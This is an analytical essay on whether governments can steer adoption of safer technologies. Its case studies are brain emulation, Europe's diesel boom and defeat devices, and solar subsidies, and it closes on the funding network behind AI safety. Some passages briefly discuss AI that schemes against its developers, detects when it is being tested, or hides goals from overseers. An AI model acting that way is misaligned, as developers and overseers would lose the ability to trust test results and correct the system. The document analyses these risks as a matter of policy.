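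*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) quotes Schons's estimate that a first human emulation could cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive by the late 2040s, though he thought it might take 20 to 50 years longer. The memo predicts that AI will match people at most mental work well before then.

It also expects emulations to be too expensive to compete. Each one would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Small errors in an emulation's learning rules could affect it like a drug, so that the scanned person woke up "effectively drunk or insane". On these estimates, a push to build an emulation would probably not succeed in time to make AI safer, and its side effects would matter more than its goal.

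### Have language models weakened the coupling?

Neural networks began as a simplified model of the brain, but AI and neuroscience have since gone separate ways, a split that Sussillo (2026), in *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?*, traces. The memo finds that neuroscience has contributed almost nothing to AI in the last five years. It estimates the effect of spending $100 million on emulation by multiplying neuroscience's share of AI progress, about 3 percent, by the money's share of a year's relevant neuroscience spending, about 7 percent:

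0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

Less generous assumptions give 0.2 days, and more generous ones give 4. These are rough figures, which the memo's author produced with the help of Anthropic's Claude. They also rest on the assumption that a dollar spent on emulation is no more useful to AI than any other dollar of relevant neuroscience. The coupling argument implies that it is more useful, because emulation researchers deliberately look for the mechanisms that make brains intelligent. Even if their work were ten times as useful to AI, $100 million would speed AI up by only about eight days.

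Weaker coupling doesn't necessarily make a push worthwhile. If language models are likely to win the race anyway, the foundation's money might raise the chance of emulation by 0.1 points and the chance of brain-inspired AI by 0.2. With the risks in the table, the push would still increase the overall risk, but by only 0.02 points.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, thinks the coupling could become important again. He expects a different kind of algorithm to displace language models, one closer to the algorithm the human cortex uses to learn. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and people with the same basic brain design invented farming, science and rockets. To Byrnes this suggests a fairly simple method of learning that nobody has discovered yet. He guesses that an AI using it could reach human level on roughly one gaming graphics card, which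 would leave very little time to react.

Byrnes also expects brain-like AI to be much harder to align than a language model. Language models pick up a lot of their behavior by imitating human writing. He expects brain-like AI to learn mainly through reinforcement learning, so its motives would depend on a reward function that nobody yet knows how to write. He thinks it would be far more prone than a language model to scheming against its developers.

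Critics of this view argue that neuroscientists have looked for the brain's method for decades without finding it, so there is little reason to expect a breakthrough soon. Byrnes's view also depends on language models running into limits. In 2026 he called them virtuosos at applying existing knowledge, which he contrasted with working out something new. One reader objected that training on automatically checked results could teach language models to solve problems that no person has solved.

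Investors are nevertheless funding brain-inspired AI. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) covers a company that wants to use ideas from the brain to build models that need much less power. By the memo's estimate, emulation research receives only tens of millions of dollars a year. If Flourish finds the brain's learning method on its own, emulation research will have less to reveal to AI developers. Until then, Flourish has the motive and the money to use any partial results from emulation research.

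### Choosing which parts of the brain to study

Byrnes mostly agrees with the 2026 essay about projects that aim at a complete emulation, but in the comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default*, he defends studying the parts of the brain that produce innate drives such as loneliness and compassion. He wants researchers to leave the cortex's learning method alone. Understanding the innate drives could help people design an AI with kind motives, and he thinks it would do little to make AI more capable.

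The drives come from a few thousand small groups of neurons. Laboratories carefully describe about ten of these groups a year, so describing them all would take centuries. A connectome would show researchers which groups to study first. Byrnes accepts that mapping the brain might speed up AI slightly, but thinks the likely gain for alignment is worth that risk.

The essay's author doesn't strongly claim that mapping alone is dangerous, but distrusts this kind of trade. Safety researchers have often promised a lot of alignment progress for a little acceleration, and funders have been bad at telling which projects would deliver it. The author compares the situation to a used-car lot, which probably has a good deal somewhere, but a buyer who can't tell good cars from bad should shop elsewhere. Byrnes replied that refusing every such trade would rule out almost all published alignment work, and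 that the weight people give to the harm of speeding up AI should be "high but not infinite".

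## Europe's turn to diesel cars: a well-meant choice that became hard to reverse

Steering can also backfire after people have adopted the favoured technology. From the 1990s, European governments encouraged drivers to switch from petrol to diesel cars, partly because diesels emit less carbon dioxide (CO2) per kilometre, and tens of millions did. The switch did little or nothing for the climate, and on the road the cars emitted several times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that damage health. By the time this was widely known, about two-fifths of Europe's cars ran on diesel, and carmakers and tax systems had adapted to diesel.

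### Why governments favoured diesel

Diesel's tax advantage is older than climate policy. Most European governments taxed diesel less than petrol to help road hauliers, who burned most of it. In the late 1980s only about 15 percent of private cars used diesel. Oil refiners also stood to gain from diesel cars, according to *Critical evaluation of the European diesel car boom* (Cames and Helmers, 2013). Refining crude oil produces petrol and heavier fuels together. As homes switched to gas heating and France to nuclear power, refiners needed a new market for the heavier fuels, and diesel cars provided one. In 1985, before committing to diesel engines, Peugeot obtained a promise of lower diesel taxes from the French government.

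Climate change became a reason to favour diesel cars in the 1990s. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, the European Union (EU) promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 8 percent. Lorries already ran on diesel, but switching cars to it might help. In 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, made a voluntary agreement with the European Commission to cut the average emissions of new cars to 140 grams of CO2 per kilometre by 2008. The agreement didn't require any particular technology, but ACEA planned to rely heavily on more efficient diesel engines. It had asked for a guarantee of "no negative measures against diesel-fuelled cars", and got a vaguer promise not to hamper the spread of CO2-efficient technologies. The Commission had not done its own technical studies of how carmakers could cut CO2 or what it would cost them.

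The EU's pollution limits also favoured diesel. Euro 1 treated both fuels alike in 1992, but from 1996 Euro 2 let diesels emit 40 percent more NOx and unburnt fuel than petrol cars. From Euro 3 to Euro 5, the NOx limit for diesels was about three times the limit for petrol cars. American limits were the same for both fuels.

Governments then began to base car taxes on CO2. Britain did this in 2001, and by 2008 fourteen EU countries had such a tax. Britain taxed petrol and diesel equally, so it encouraged diesel through the car tax. Such a tax can favour diesel without mentioning it, because it rewards low CO2 and ignores NOx. In Norway, diesel's share of new cars rose from less than 10 percent around 2000 to 74 percent in 2007, the year the government based its car tax on CO2. Cames and Helmers call the tax the key trigger, but it can't explain the whole increase, because figures from the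 U.S. Department of Energy show the share rising very quickly from 2004.

Industrial interests are clearest in the defence of the lenient NOx limits. Shortly before the Commission introduced Euro 5, its vice-president for industry, Günter Verheugen, stressed that the standard would not make European carmakers less competitive. Miravete, Moral and Thurk (2018), in *Fuel taxation, emissions policy, and competitive advantage*, estimate that low diesel taxes and lenient NOx rules protected those carmakers as much as an import tariff two to three times the official rate. The carmakers' gain does not prove that officials intended it. Cutting CO2 seems to have been a real aim, but governments chose a way to do it that suited their own carmakers.

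### How much of the boom did policy cause?

Diesel's share of new cars in Europe was about 10 percent in 1990. It climbed steadily to 53.6 percent in 2007, according to WardsAuto, and dipped in 2009, when governments paid people to buy cheaper cars. Estimates for 2011 range from 52 to 58 percent, depending on the source and the countries it covers. The share that year was above 70 percent in Belgium, France, Spain and Norway.

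Cames and Helmers assume that without government and industry support, diesels would have stayed at about 15 percent of all cars on the road. On that assumption, the support added some 45 million diesel cars. Marrero, Rodríguez-López and González (2019) reach a very different result in *Car usage, CO2 emissions and fuel taxes in Europe*, using an economic model of 13 countries. They find that taxes on fuel and cars explain at most about 8 percent of the growth in diesel cars between 1999 and 2015. Most of the rest came from buyers' tastes and European carmakers' growing skill at making diesels.

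If Marrero and colleagues are right, tax policy did little to cause the boom. But their estimate covers only taxes and subsidies, and the lenient NOx limits may have mattered more. An earlier version of the Miravete study, *Innovation, Emissions Policy, and Competitive Advantage* (2015), concludes that emissions policy, not fuel taxes, enabled diesels to spread. Carmakers had also specialised in diesel partly because governments had already made the fuel cheap, so some of the effect attributed to industry in the model may be a delayed effect of policy.

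Governments could hold diesel back, as the Netherlands and Greece did. The Netherlands taxed diesel fuel lightly but diesel cars heavily, and diesel's share of new cars there stayed between 20 and 30 percent. Greece banned diesel cars from Athens and Thessaloniki in 1991 to reduce air pollution, and had the lowest diesel share in the EU.

### Clean in the laboratory, dirty on the road

Carmakers made diesels more efficient partly by injecting the fuel at higher pressure, which also increased NOx. In the air, NOx helps form ozone and fine particles, both of which can kill people with heart or lung disease. Regulators checked compliance by running each new model through a fixed driving cycle in a laboratory.

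Between Euro 3 and Euro 5, the EU cut the NOx limit for diesel cars by almost two-thirds. *Impacts and mitigation of excess diesel NOx emissions* (Anenberg, Miller and colleagues, 2017) reports that average emissions on the road fell only from 0.82 to 0.80 grams per kilometre. Euro 6 cars still emitted 0.45 grams, more than five times their limit of 0.08. Using roadside sensor measurements, IVL's *On-Road Emission Performance of Late Model Diesel and Gasoline Vehicles* also describes real-world NOx from diesel cars as "virtually unchanged" from Euro 2 to Euro 5.

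Researchers published strong evidence of the problem before it became a scandal. In October 2014, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, reported road tests of Euro 6 diesels. ICCT (2014) found that the cars emitted 7.1 times the NOx limit on average. The worst emitted 25.4 times the limit, but the best just met it, so carmakers already had the technology to comply on the road.

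In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting cars with a "defeat device", software that detected an emissions test and switched on the pollution controls. About 11 million cars worldwide had it. Anenberg and colleagues point out, however, that most excess NOx was legal, because the rules called for tests under narrow laboratory conditions and allowed higher emissions in normal driving. Researchers at the University of Leeds found little difference between manufacturers, which fits this explanation, although their data couldn't show which ones had used defeat devices.

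Anenberg and colleagues estimated how many people the excess killed in 2015:

1. They combined more than 30 studies of real-world emissions to calculate how much NOx diesel vehicles emitted in 11 markets with about 80 percent of the world's diesel sales.
2. They calculated what the same vehicles would have emitted if each had met its legal limit. The difference was 4.6 million tonnes.
3. A computer model of the atmosphere turned this difference into extra fine particles and ozone in each area.
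4. They used local death rates and the results of earlier health studies to convert the extra pollution into early deaths.

The estimate was about 38,000 deaths worldwide, with a 95 percent interval of 23,000 to 47,000. This interval covers only uncertainty about the health effects, not about emissions or how pollution spreads. Lorries and buses caused most of the harm outside the EU. About 11,500 of the deaths were in the EU, and ICCT (2017) attributes six in ten of those to diesel cars and vans, or roughly 7,000 in one year.

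That figure doesn't measure the harm from choosing diesel over petrol. It may be too high because it counts every diesel car, including those people would have bought without encouragement. But it compares these cars with diesels that met their emission limits, which were looser than the limits for petrol cars, and it leaves out the direct effects of breathing NOx.

### Was there ever a large climate benefit?

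A diesel typically travels about 35 percent further on a litre of fuel than a similar petrol car, so it needs 26 percent less fuel for the same trip. But a litre of diesel contains about 14 percent more carbon. Its CO2 emissions relative to the petrol car's are therefore

(1 / 1.35) × 1.14 ≈ 0.84

or about 16 percent less. That agrees with a comparison Cames and Helmers cite, in which diesel models emitted 15 percent less CO2 than their petrol equivalents and hybrids 30 percent less.

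The average new diesel saved much less than this, because buyers chose heavier and more powerful diesels and petrol engines improved. By 2010 the official figures for new diesels were only 1.5 percent below those for new petrol cars. Diesels also emitted more soot, which warms the climate by absorbing sunlight. Cames and Helmers calculate that the extra soot from a diesel sold between 1995 and 2003 had about three times the climate effect of the CO2 it saved. They conclude that the boom made global warming slightly worse.

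A later study, *CO2-equivalent emissions from European passenger vehicles in the years 1995–2015* (Helmers, Leitão and colleagues, 2019), gives a less negative result. It used about 784,000 fuel-record entries from real drivers and fleets to model the lifetime emissions of every car sold in 15 countries over those two decades, and compared the total with a scenario in which diesel's share of sales stayed at its 1995 level. The totals differed by only 0.4 percent, or about 45 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent. The uncertainty about soot's warming effect alone was about 500 million tonnes, so the study can't show whether the boom helped or hurt the climate. It does make a large benefit look unlikely, but it isn't independent of the earlier study, because Helmers worked on both.

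Marrero and colleagues list five studies, including Sullivan et al. (2004) and Zervas (2010), which argued that a shift to diesel could save energy and cut CO2. The disagreement over diesel is partly about what to compare. A diesel emits less CO2 than a similar petrol car driven the same distance, but diesels averaged about 19,000 kilometres a year and petrol cars about 11,500. Much of that gap probably existed because people who drove a lot chose diesel to save on fuel. Some of it was a rebound effect, in which cheaper driving leads people to drive more. Helmers and colleagues cite an estimate that extra driving cancelled about half of diesel's theoretical savings, and bigger cars another quarter.

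### How diesel became locked in

Diesel is a clear case of lock-in, since governments and carmakers kept to it after its faults were known because switching would have cost them so much. By 2002 the Commission itself had concluded that diesel's environmental record gave no reason to tax it less than petrol. Yet diesel's share of new cars went on rising for another five years. Five things held it in place:

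- **Factories.** Carmakers had invested heavily in diesel engines and were earning large profits from them, while much of their capacity to make petrol engines sat idle.
- **Skills.** European firms and their suppliers led the world in diesel. Hybrids would have required them to combine electric motors with combustion engines, which meant new expertise and large investments that they preferred to put off.
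- **Taxes.** EU countries had to agree unanimously to change the fuel tax rules. The Commission proposed more equal taxes in 2002 and again in 2011, and met strong resistance both times.
- **The fleet.** A car built in Western Europe in 1990 lasted 16 years on average. By 2014 the EU had 104 million diesel cars, whose owners wanted cheap fuel.
- **Political interests.** Luxembourg and other small countries kept diesel taxes low to attract foreign lorries, and their neighbours used this as a reason not to raise their own. The European Parliament rejected the 2002 proposal partly because it would hurt a car industry with an advantage in diesel.

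Meanwhile, one of the original reasons for favouring diesel had disappeared. Refiners had once needed drivers to use up surplus fuel, but demand grew beyond what they could easily produce. France already had to import diesel around 1989, when its industry ministry planned to raise its tax on the fuel. The plan leaked, hauliers protested, and the government dropped it. Europe later bought more diesel from Russia, and producing that fuel emitted more CO2.

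The Collingridge dilemma explains only part of this, because regulators knew from the start that diesels emitted more NOx and set separate limits to allow it. But they lacked an accurate measure of how much more the cars emitted on the road.

### What diesel may have delayed

Critics most often mention hybrids as the alternative. Japan's diesel share was similar to Europe's in the early 1990s, but Japan then phased diesels out. Toyota and its rivals mass-produced hybrids from 1997, and by 2014 hybrids made up 17 percent of Japanese car sales. European carmakers had no hybrid until 2009, when Mercedes introduced one that cost twice as much as Toyota's Prius. Toyota's hybrid manager had warned that diesels would cost as much as hybrids once they had all the equipment needed to clean their exhaust. Lenient emission limits let European firms put off that expense.

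The development of petrol engines may have suffered too. Daimler began mass-producing diesels with a new high-pressure injection system in 1997, but Volkswagen didn't offer comparable petrol engines until 2005, and Ford didn't until 2012. Modernised petrol engines nearly closed the gap in CO2 emissions. A 2009 Volkswagen Passat with a small turbocharged petrol engine officially emitted 157 grams of CO2 per kilometre, only 5 grams more than the diesel version. Cames and Helmers believe that equal investment in petrol engines would have removed most of diesel's advantage years earlier. This is plausible, but comparing a few similar cars can't show what engineers would have achieved.

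The comparison with Japan is suggestive but has a similar weakness. Japanese companies led the world in hybrids, so a Europe without diesel support might have bought more ordinary petrol cars instead. Miravete and colleagues predict something like this, with buyers moving to imported petrol models. Helmers and colleagues also modelled a Europe that had promoted gas-powered cars and adopted hybrids as quickly as Japan. Emissions in that scenario were 3.4 percent lower than the real total, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily. Hybrids took off only after about 2008 in the model, so they had little time to lower emissions by 2015. They would probably have done more for air quality, since Japanese hybrids emitted only about 6 milligrams of NOx per kilometre.

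There is less evidence that diesel delayed electric cars. In 2017 the campaign group Transport & Environment warned that if Europe kept favouring diesel in its taxes and regulations, it could end up importing its electric cars from China. That was a prediction by an opponent of diesel, made after diesel's decline had begun.

### Reversing the choice

The Volkswagen scandal sped up a decline that had already started. Diesel's share of new cars was falling in four of Western Europe's five largest markets before the news broke, according to Autovista24's *The accelerating decline in the diesel share of new cars* (2018). In the 15 countries that made up the EU before 2004, diesel's share fell from 52.1 percent in 2015 to 49.9 percent in 2016. In 2017 the EU began requiring new models to pass an on-road emissions test using portable equipment. In the first ten months of 2026, diesels were down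 to 6.9 percent of new cars in the EU, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's car market grew by 5.4% over the past 10 months* (2026). That figure excludes diesel hybrids, which ACEA counts separately.

Diesel's share of new-car sales took about eleven years to fall from half to a fifteenth, and by then 24 years had passed since the Commission first proposed ending diesel's tax advantage. The fleet changes more slowly. If a diesel sold in 2016 lasts the usual 16 years, it will be on the road until 2032. Some older diesels go to Central and Eastern Europe, where they continue to pollute.

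The total harm is hard to add up because it fell on so many different people. Carmakers lost much of the value of their investment in diesel, and people living near busy roads breathed the pollution for as long as the old cars remained in use. In *Decline in diesel car sales offset by more demand for petrol* (2017), ACEA warned that the return to petrol would also make CO2 targets harder to meet. Official test figures supported this warning. But Helmers and colleagues found no appreciable difference in real-world CO2 between new diesel and petrol cars after 2011, so the return to petrol probably did little harm to the climate.

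The policy probably backfired for governments that wanted a cooler climate without dirtier air, to the extent that they caused the diesel boom. But it worked well for about twenty years for those that mainly wanted to protect their carmakers.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

European governments judged cars largely by their CO2 emissions per kilometre, while a harm not captured by that measure grew. A regulator that judged AI designs by a single measure, such as opaque serial depth, would risk the same result.

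AI models can detect when they are being tested, as the defeat device could. But the legal part of the gap between laboratory and road emissions may be the more useful warning, because it required no deception. Carmakers designed engines to pass a known test, and passing it gradually became poor evidence of how the cars behaved on the road. An AI developer who trains models until they pass a known safety test could unintentionally create a similar gap between test results and behavior in use.

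Portable sensors eventually settled the argument about diesel, because they can easily measure the NOx a car emits on the road. Overseers can also monitor AI systems in ordinary use, but they have no instrument that detects a hidden goal. Diesel's harm was also spread over many years and millions of journeys, which left time to correct the mistake, while a single disaster with a very capable AI might leave no such time.

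Lock-in should be weaker for AI in one important way. Cars stay on the road for 16 years, while AI companies replace their models within months and can move customers to the new ones almost at once. But the cars already on the road were only one of the things that kept diesel in place. A government that had promoted an AI design might also defend it to protect its own companies.

Diesel's tax advantage lasted partly because it continued by default unless every EU government agreed to end it. A government that favours an AI design could avoid this by setting an end date for its support from the start, so that advocates would have to justify renewing it with newer evidence.

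## Solar power: steering that overcame a cost disadvantage

Some of the governments that favoured diesel cars for the sake of the climate also backed solar power, with much better results. Solar electricity once cost far more than electricity from coal or gas. Governments paid people to use it anyway, and it is now among the cheapest sources of electricity. Solar power is therefore the strongest counterexample to the view that nobody can steer the world towards a safer but less competitive technology.

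### The dispute over solar

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel defended that view in an online discussion of Ryan Greenblatt's doubts about changing the AI paradigm. He wrote that when a profitable technology does harm, people can reduce the harm, add safeguards or regulate the technology. He was suspicious of a further option, developing a harmless alternative that is slightly less competitive. He thought people overestimate their power to cause such a switch and favour the idea partly because it sounds good. Plastic billiard balls replaced ivory ones and spared elephants, but mainly because plastic was much cheaper.

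He accepted that solar was the best counterexample to his view. But solar supplied only about 2 percent of the world's energy, and he doubted that policy had done much to make it competitive. He thought deploying technologies that were already competitive, such as nuclear fission, generally had a better record.

Habryka answered that solar and wind already made up a very large share of energy production, and that renewables had reached about 40 percent in the European Union. Gietelink Oldenziel replied that this figure was for European electricity, whereas he was talking about all the energy the world uses. He added that even if solar replaced fossil fuels, that wouldn't prove policy was the reason.

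### How much energy solar supplies

Solar panels generated 2,778 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, more than ten times as much as in 2015, according to Fulghum, Suarez and colleagues (2026), in *Global Electricity Review 2026*. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts solar's share of the world's electricity at 8.7 percent, just behind nuclear power's 8.8 percent. The world's total energy supply, which includes fuel for vehicles, heating and factories, was just over 600 exajoules. In the same unit, solar supplied

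2,778 × 0.0036 ≈ 10 exajoules

or about 1.7 percent of the total. By the measure he chose, Gietelink Oldenziel's figure is still about right.

That measure makes solar look smaller than it is. Evans and Nam (2026) explain in *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* that the measure counts all the energy in coal, oil and gas but only the electricity that solar panels produce. About two-thirds of the total is lost, mostly as waste heat, before it moves a car or warms a home. If only 200 of the 600 exajoules do useful work, solar's share is closer to 5 percent.

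Habryka's 40 percent covered only electricity and included hydroelectric dams, most of which were not built because of recent climate policy. But Europe's share is not far above the world's. Fulghum and colleagues report that renewables produced 33.8 percent of the world's electricity in 2025, with wind and solar alone producing 17 percent. The larger limitation is that electricity makes up only about 22 percent of the energy that people and businesses consume.

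Solar's share of growth is much larger than its share of the total. It met three-quarters of the increase in electricity demand in 2025, and the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* (2026) lists it as the largest contributor to growth in the world's energy supply. Solar has changed how the world makes electricity, but it hasn't solved climate change. The use of coal, oil and gas also reached record levels in 2025, and carbon dioxide emissions from energy rose by 1.1 percent.

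Gietelink Oldenziel's comparisons have held up less well. He thought wind would probably never compete without large subsidies, but the cost of onshore wind fell by 70 percent in a decade, according to Our World in Data's *Solar panel prices have fallen by around 20% every time global capacity*. Nuclear plants, his example of a competitive technology ready to deploy, produced only 3 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2010.

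### The learning rate

In 1936 the aerospace engineer Theodore Wright noticed that costs tend to fall by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. That percentage is the technology's learning rate. Our World in Data gives a rate of 20 percent for solar panels, so each doubling leaves the price at 0.8 times what it was. After three doublings, a panel that cost $100 costs

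$100 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ $51

The early doublings come quickly because the starting quantity is tiny. In 1976 the world had 0.3 megawatts of solar panels, which cost $106 per watt of capacity. By 2019 it had 578,553 megawatts, and the price was $0.38 per watt, according to Our World in Data's *Solar PV module prices vs. cumulative capacity*, which adjusts for inflation. Capacity doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, and the price fell by an average of about 24 percent per doubling. At 20 percent per doubling, it would have fallen to about $1.

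A learning rate shows that panels got cheaper as more were made, but it doesn't show why. Making more panels may have lowered their price, but lower prices also increased sales, and research that would have happened anyway could have caused both. The curve therefore doesn't rule out ordinary technical progress as the explanation.

### Policy or ordinary progress?

Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, tried to separate the causes of the fall in panel costs from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $1.08 in 2012. They wrote an equation for the cost of a panel based on its physical features and how factories made it, then used data for 1980, 2001 and 2012 to calculate how much each change contributed. The largest contribution, 23 percent, came from panels converting more of the sunlight into electricity. Cheaper materials other than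 silicon contributed 21 percent, and cheaper silicon 16 percent.

Next, they matched each change to the kind of activity that had probably produced it. Research and development accounted for 59 percent of the fall in cost, larger factories and bulk buying for 22 percent, and practice on the production line for 7 percent. Policies that create customers, such as subsidies for buyers, encourage the last two and also give companies a reason to do research. Kavlak and colleagues assumed that companies did about half the research, which makes the contribution of these policies

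22 + 7 + (59 / 2) ≈ 59 percent

If private research had achieved nothing, which they consider unlikely, the figure would still be about 29 percent. Government laboratories also did some of the remaining research, so policy, broadly defined, contributed more than this.

These results are strong evidence against Gietelink Oldenziel's guess that policy had a small effect, but they aren't conclusive. The calculation attributes all the effects of market growth to policy, although some customers would have bought panels without a subsidy. Kavlak and colleagues also estimate that up to 23 percent of the fall in cost came from outside the solar industry, largely from computer chip makers, who had learned to produce and slice pure silicon for their own purposes.

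About $25 of the $28 drop came before 2001, when few governments were subsidising solar for climate reasons. The remaining $3 drop was still important because it cut the cost by almost three-quarters and brought solar close to competing with fossil fuels.

Gregory Nemet, who studies energy innovation at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, interviewed 75 people in 18 countries to find out who did what in the development of solar power. *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (Nemet, 2019) begins with the practical solar cell that Bell Labs, an American corporate laboratory, made in 1954 because it wanted power for remote telephone equipment. After the oil embargo of 1973, the US government spent heavily on solar research to reduce its dependence on imports, then cut the budget by 90 percent in the early 1980s.

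Japanese electronics companies sustained solar technology by putting small cells in calculators, watches and toys. In 1994 Japan began paying half the cost of rooftop panels, and it reduced that share to zero over ten years. About 200,000 households took part.

Germany went much further in 2000 with a renewable energy law that guaranteed anyone who installed panels an above-market price for their electricity for 20 years, and the solar market quadrupled. People who installed later got a lower rate, because the government expected panels to become cheaper. Support therefore fell as it became less necessary, whereas diesel's tax advantage continued by default.

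German demand attracted Chinese entrepreneurs, many of whom had trained in Australia. One group started a factory in Wuxi with $5 million, and the central government showed little interest. Chinese companies later raised hundreds of millions of dollars on the New York Stock Exchange, bought equipment from Europe and America, and built much larger factories. In *Greg Nemet on Technological Change and How Solar Became Cheap*, a Hear This Idea podcast interview, Nemet says that the US created the technology, Germany built a market for it and China made it cheap.

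Only part of this history was steering for the sake of the climate. Bell Labs and the US government had other aims, and many supporters of the German law cared as much about moving away from nuclear power and the big electricity companies. But the German subsidies were a deliberate attempt to make a cleaner technology competitive, and they led directly to the factories that made it so. Nemet thinks that if Germany had not acted, Spain, California or China might have taken its place later. Policy probably brought cheap solar power forward by years, though nobody can say how many.

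### What the subsidies cost

The host of Hear This Idea puts the cost of Germany's subsidies at more than $200 billion. Households paid through their electricity bills, while the law exempted industries that use a lot of energy. This was hard on poorer families, who spend a larger share of their income on energy. Nemet thinks the exemption was necessary because heavy industry would otherwise have blocked the law or threatened to move abroad.

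The subsidies also hurt other power producers. Solar panels cost almost nothing to run once built, so on sunny days they push down the price that every power station receives. This threatened the solvency of large German energy companies, and utilities elsewhere began to oppose solar after seeing it happen. In the US, cheap gas, wind and solar together made some nuclear plants unprofitable, and their owners closed them early. Replacing nuclear power with solar does very little for the climate.

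German politics had the same problem on a larger scale. Nemet says that coal and gas were the real opponents, but that the movement behind solar grew up seeking an alternative to nuclear power. This partly supports Gietelink Oldenziel's complaint that hopes for a new technology can draw effort away from one that already works. Nemet answers that Germany's support for solar transformed the technology for the whole world, whereas German support for nuclear power would probably have run into the obstacles nuclear met everywhere else.

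Other problems are still growing. Solar has caused trade disputes between major powers, and China now accounts for 58 percent of new installations. In a foreword to the Energy Institute's review, the consulting firm Kearney warns that power grids and storage are not expanding as fast as generation. Batteries are helping, since their cost fell by 20 percent in 2024 and another 45 percent in 2025. But the batteries installed in 2025 could move only 14 percent of that year's additional solar output to other times of day.

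### Could a safer AI design follow the same path?

Solar had decades to improve, taking about 60 years to get from the first commercial cell to electricity that could beat fossil fuels without a subsidy. Nemet considers roughly 35 of those years largely wasted and thinks better policy could have recovered about half of them, which would still have left more than 40 years of development. People who worry about AI often expect to have far less time, and one participant in the discussion of Greenblatt's view allowed perhaps five years. AI developers can test new designs much faster than anyone can build factories, but a safer paradigm probably still wouldn't have enough time to improve.

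Safer AI also lacks subsidies on the German scale. Canada and Germany have promised C$300 million for Scientist AI, about a thousandth of what Germany spent on solar. Governments could spend more, but that would not solve the whole problem. Solar electricity runs a washing machine just as well as electricity from coal, so a subsidy only had to make up for the difference in price. A safer AI system may be less capable as well as more expensive, and a subsidy can't make it do work beyond its abilities. This possible gap in capability is a large part of the competitiveness trap that Scientist AI faces.

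Solar power's falling costs are only partly comparable to those of a safer AI design. Solar panels are small, so companies could make millions of them, learn from each batch and sell the early ones to people who needed only a little power. A leading AI model is more like a nuclear plant, because developers must spend a great deal before they have anything to sell. Solar also had time to catch up because coal and gas plants were mature and improving slowly. A safer AI design would improve with research and use, but so would its rivals. If it started out twice as expensive as the leading design and both halved their costs, it would still be twice as expensive.

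The harm that solar was meant to prevent was also well understood. By the time Germany passed its law, governments had accepted that carbon dioxide warms the climate, and solar panels emit none while running, no matter how many people install. Diesel's supposed climate advantage, by contrast, depended on how the cars were built and driven. Researchers disagree about how dangerous AI is and which designs are safer, and a design that behaves well in a small model may not behave well in a much more capable one. A government that guaranteed a market for one AI design for 20 years would be taking a far greater risk than Germany did.

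Partial success also helps less in AI than in solar power. Each solar panel that replaces some coal prevents some emissions, even if the neighbours keep burning coal. If the main danger in AI is that a single very capable system escapes human control, a safer design with half the market might leave most of that danger in place. The design would help more if it also protected people against the unsafe systems, as a guardrail is meant to, or if governments concluded from its success that they could ban those systems without giving up the benefits of AI.

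Finally, solar had a public mandate. The German Greens entered government after the 1998 election and worked with Social Democrats who supported solar to get the subsidies through parliament. They had to bargain with opponents and write the costs into law, though they didn't need to convince every voter. Efforts to steer AI have mostly come from researchers, companies and charitable funders. Canada and Germany are funding research on Scientist AI, which is a step towards public backing, but the funding doesn't commit anyone to using the result.

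## The AI safety network: who may choose a technology for everyone

The people trying to steer AI towards safer designs were not elected, unlike the German politicians who subsidised solar power. Many of them belong to a small network of researchers, charities and policy staff, and a few wealthy donors fund much of its work. A group has legitimacy when people accept its right to make decisions that bind others, and critics say this network has very little. That matters even to someone who cares only about safety, because a good choice can fail if enough people reject whoever made it.

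### The network's money and people

Its best-known funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which paid for Cotra's benchmark programme. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. By December 2021 it had made $196 million in grants for work on potential risks from AI, according to *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021). Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and training for the field at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It committed another $352 million in August 2026 alone, and expected to pass $1 billion for the year.

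Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) describes many of the funders' personal and financial ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. In 2023 a senior Open Philanthropy employee sat on Anthropic's board, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president.

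People also move easily between these organisations. Christiano left OpenAI, founded the research group where METR began, and later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Carlsmith, whose estimate of AI risk Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini used, describes his move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He went to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude.

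The network's presence in government grew largely through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy helped create in 2022. Horizon trains technology specialists and pays their salaries while they work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, which a 1970 law allows. By October 2023, each of the three senators leading work on AI legislation with the Senate majority leader had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counts nine placements with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) advertises placements of up to two years and a community of more than 100 fellows and alumni.

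Think tanks have received much larger sums. Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology $97 million in two grants, nearly all of the center's funding. In 2023, Open Philanthropy gave the RAND Corporation more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity.

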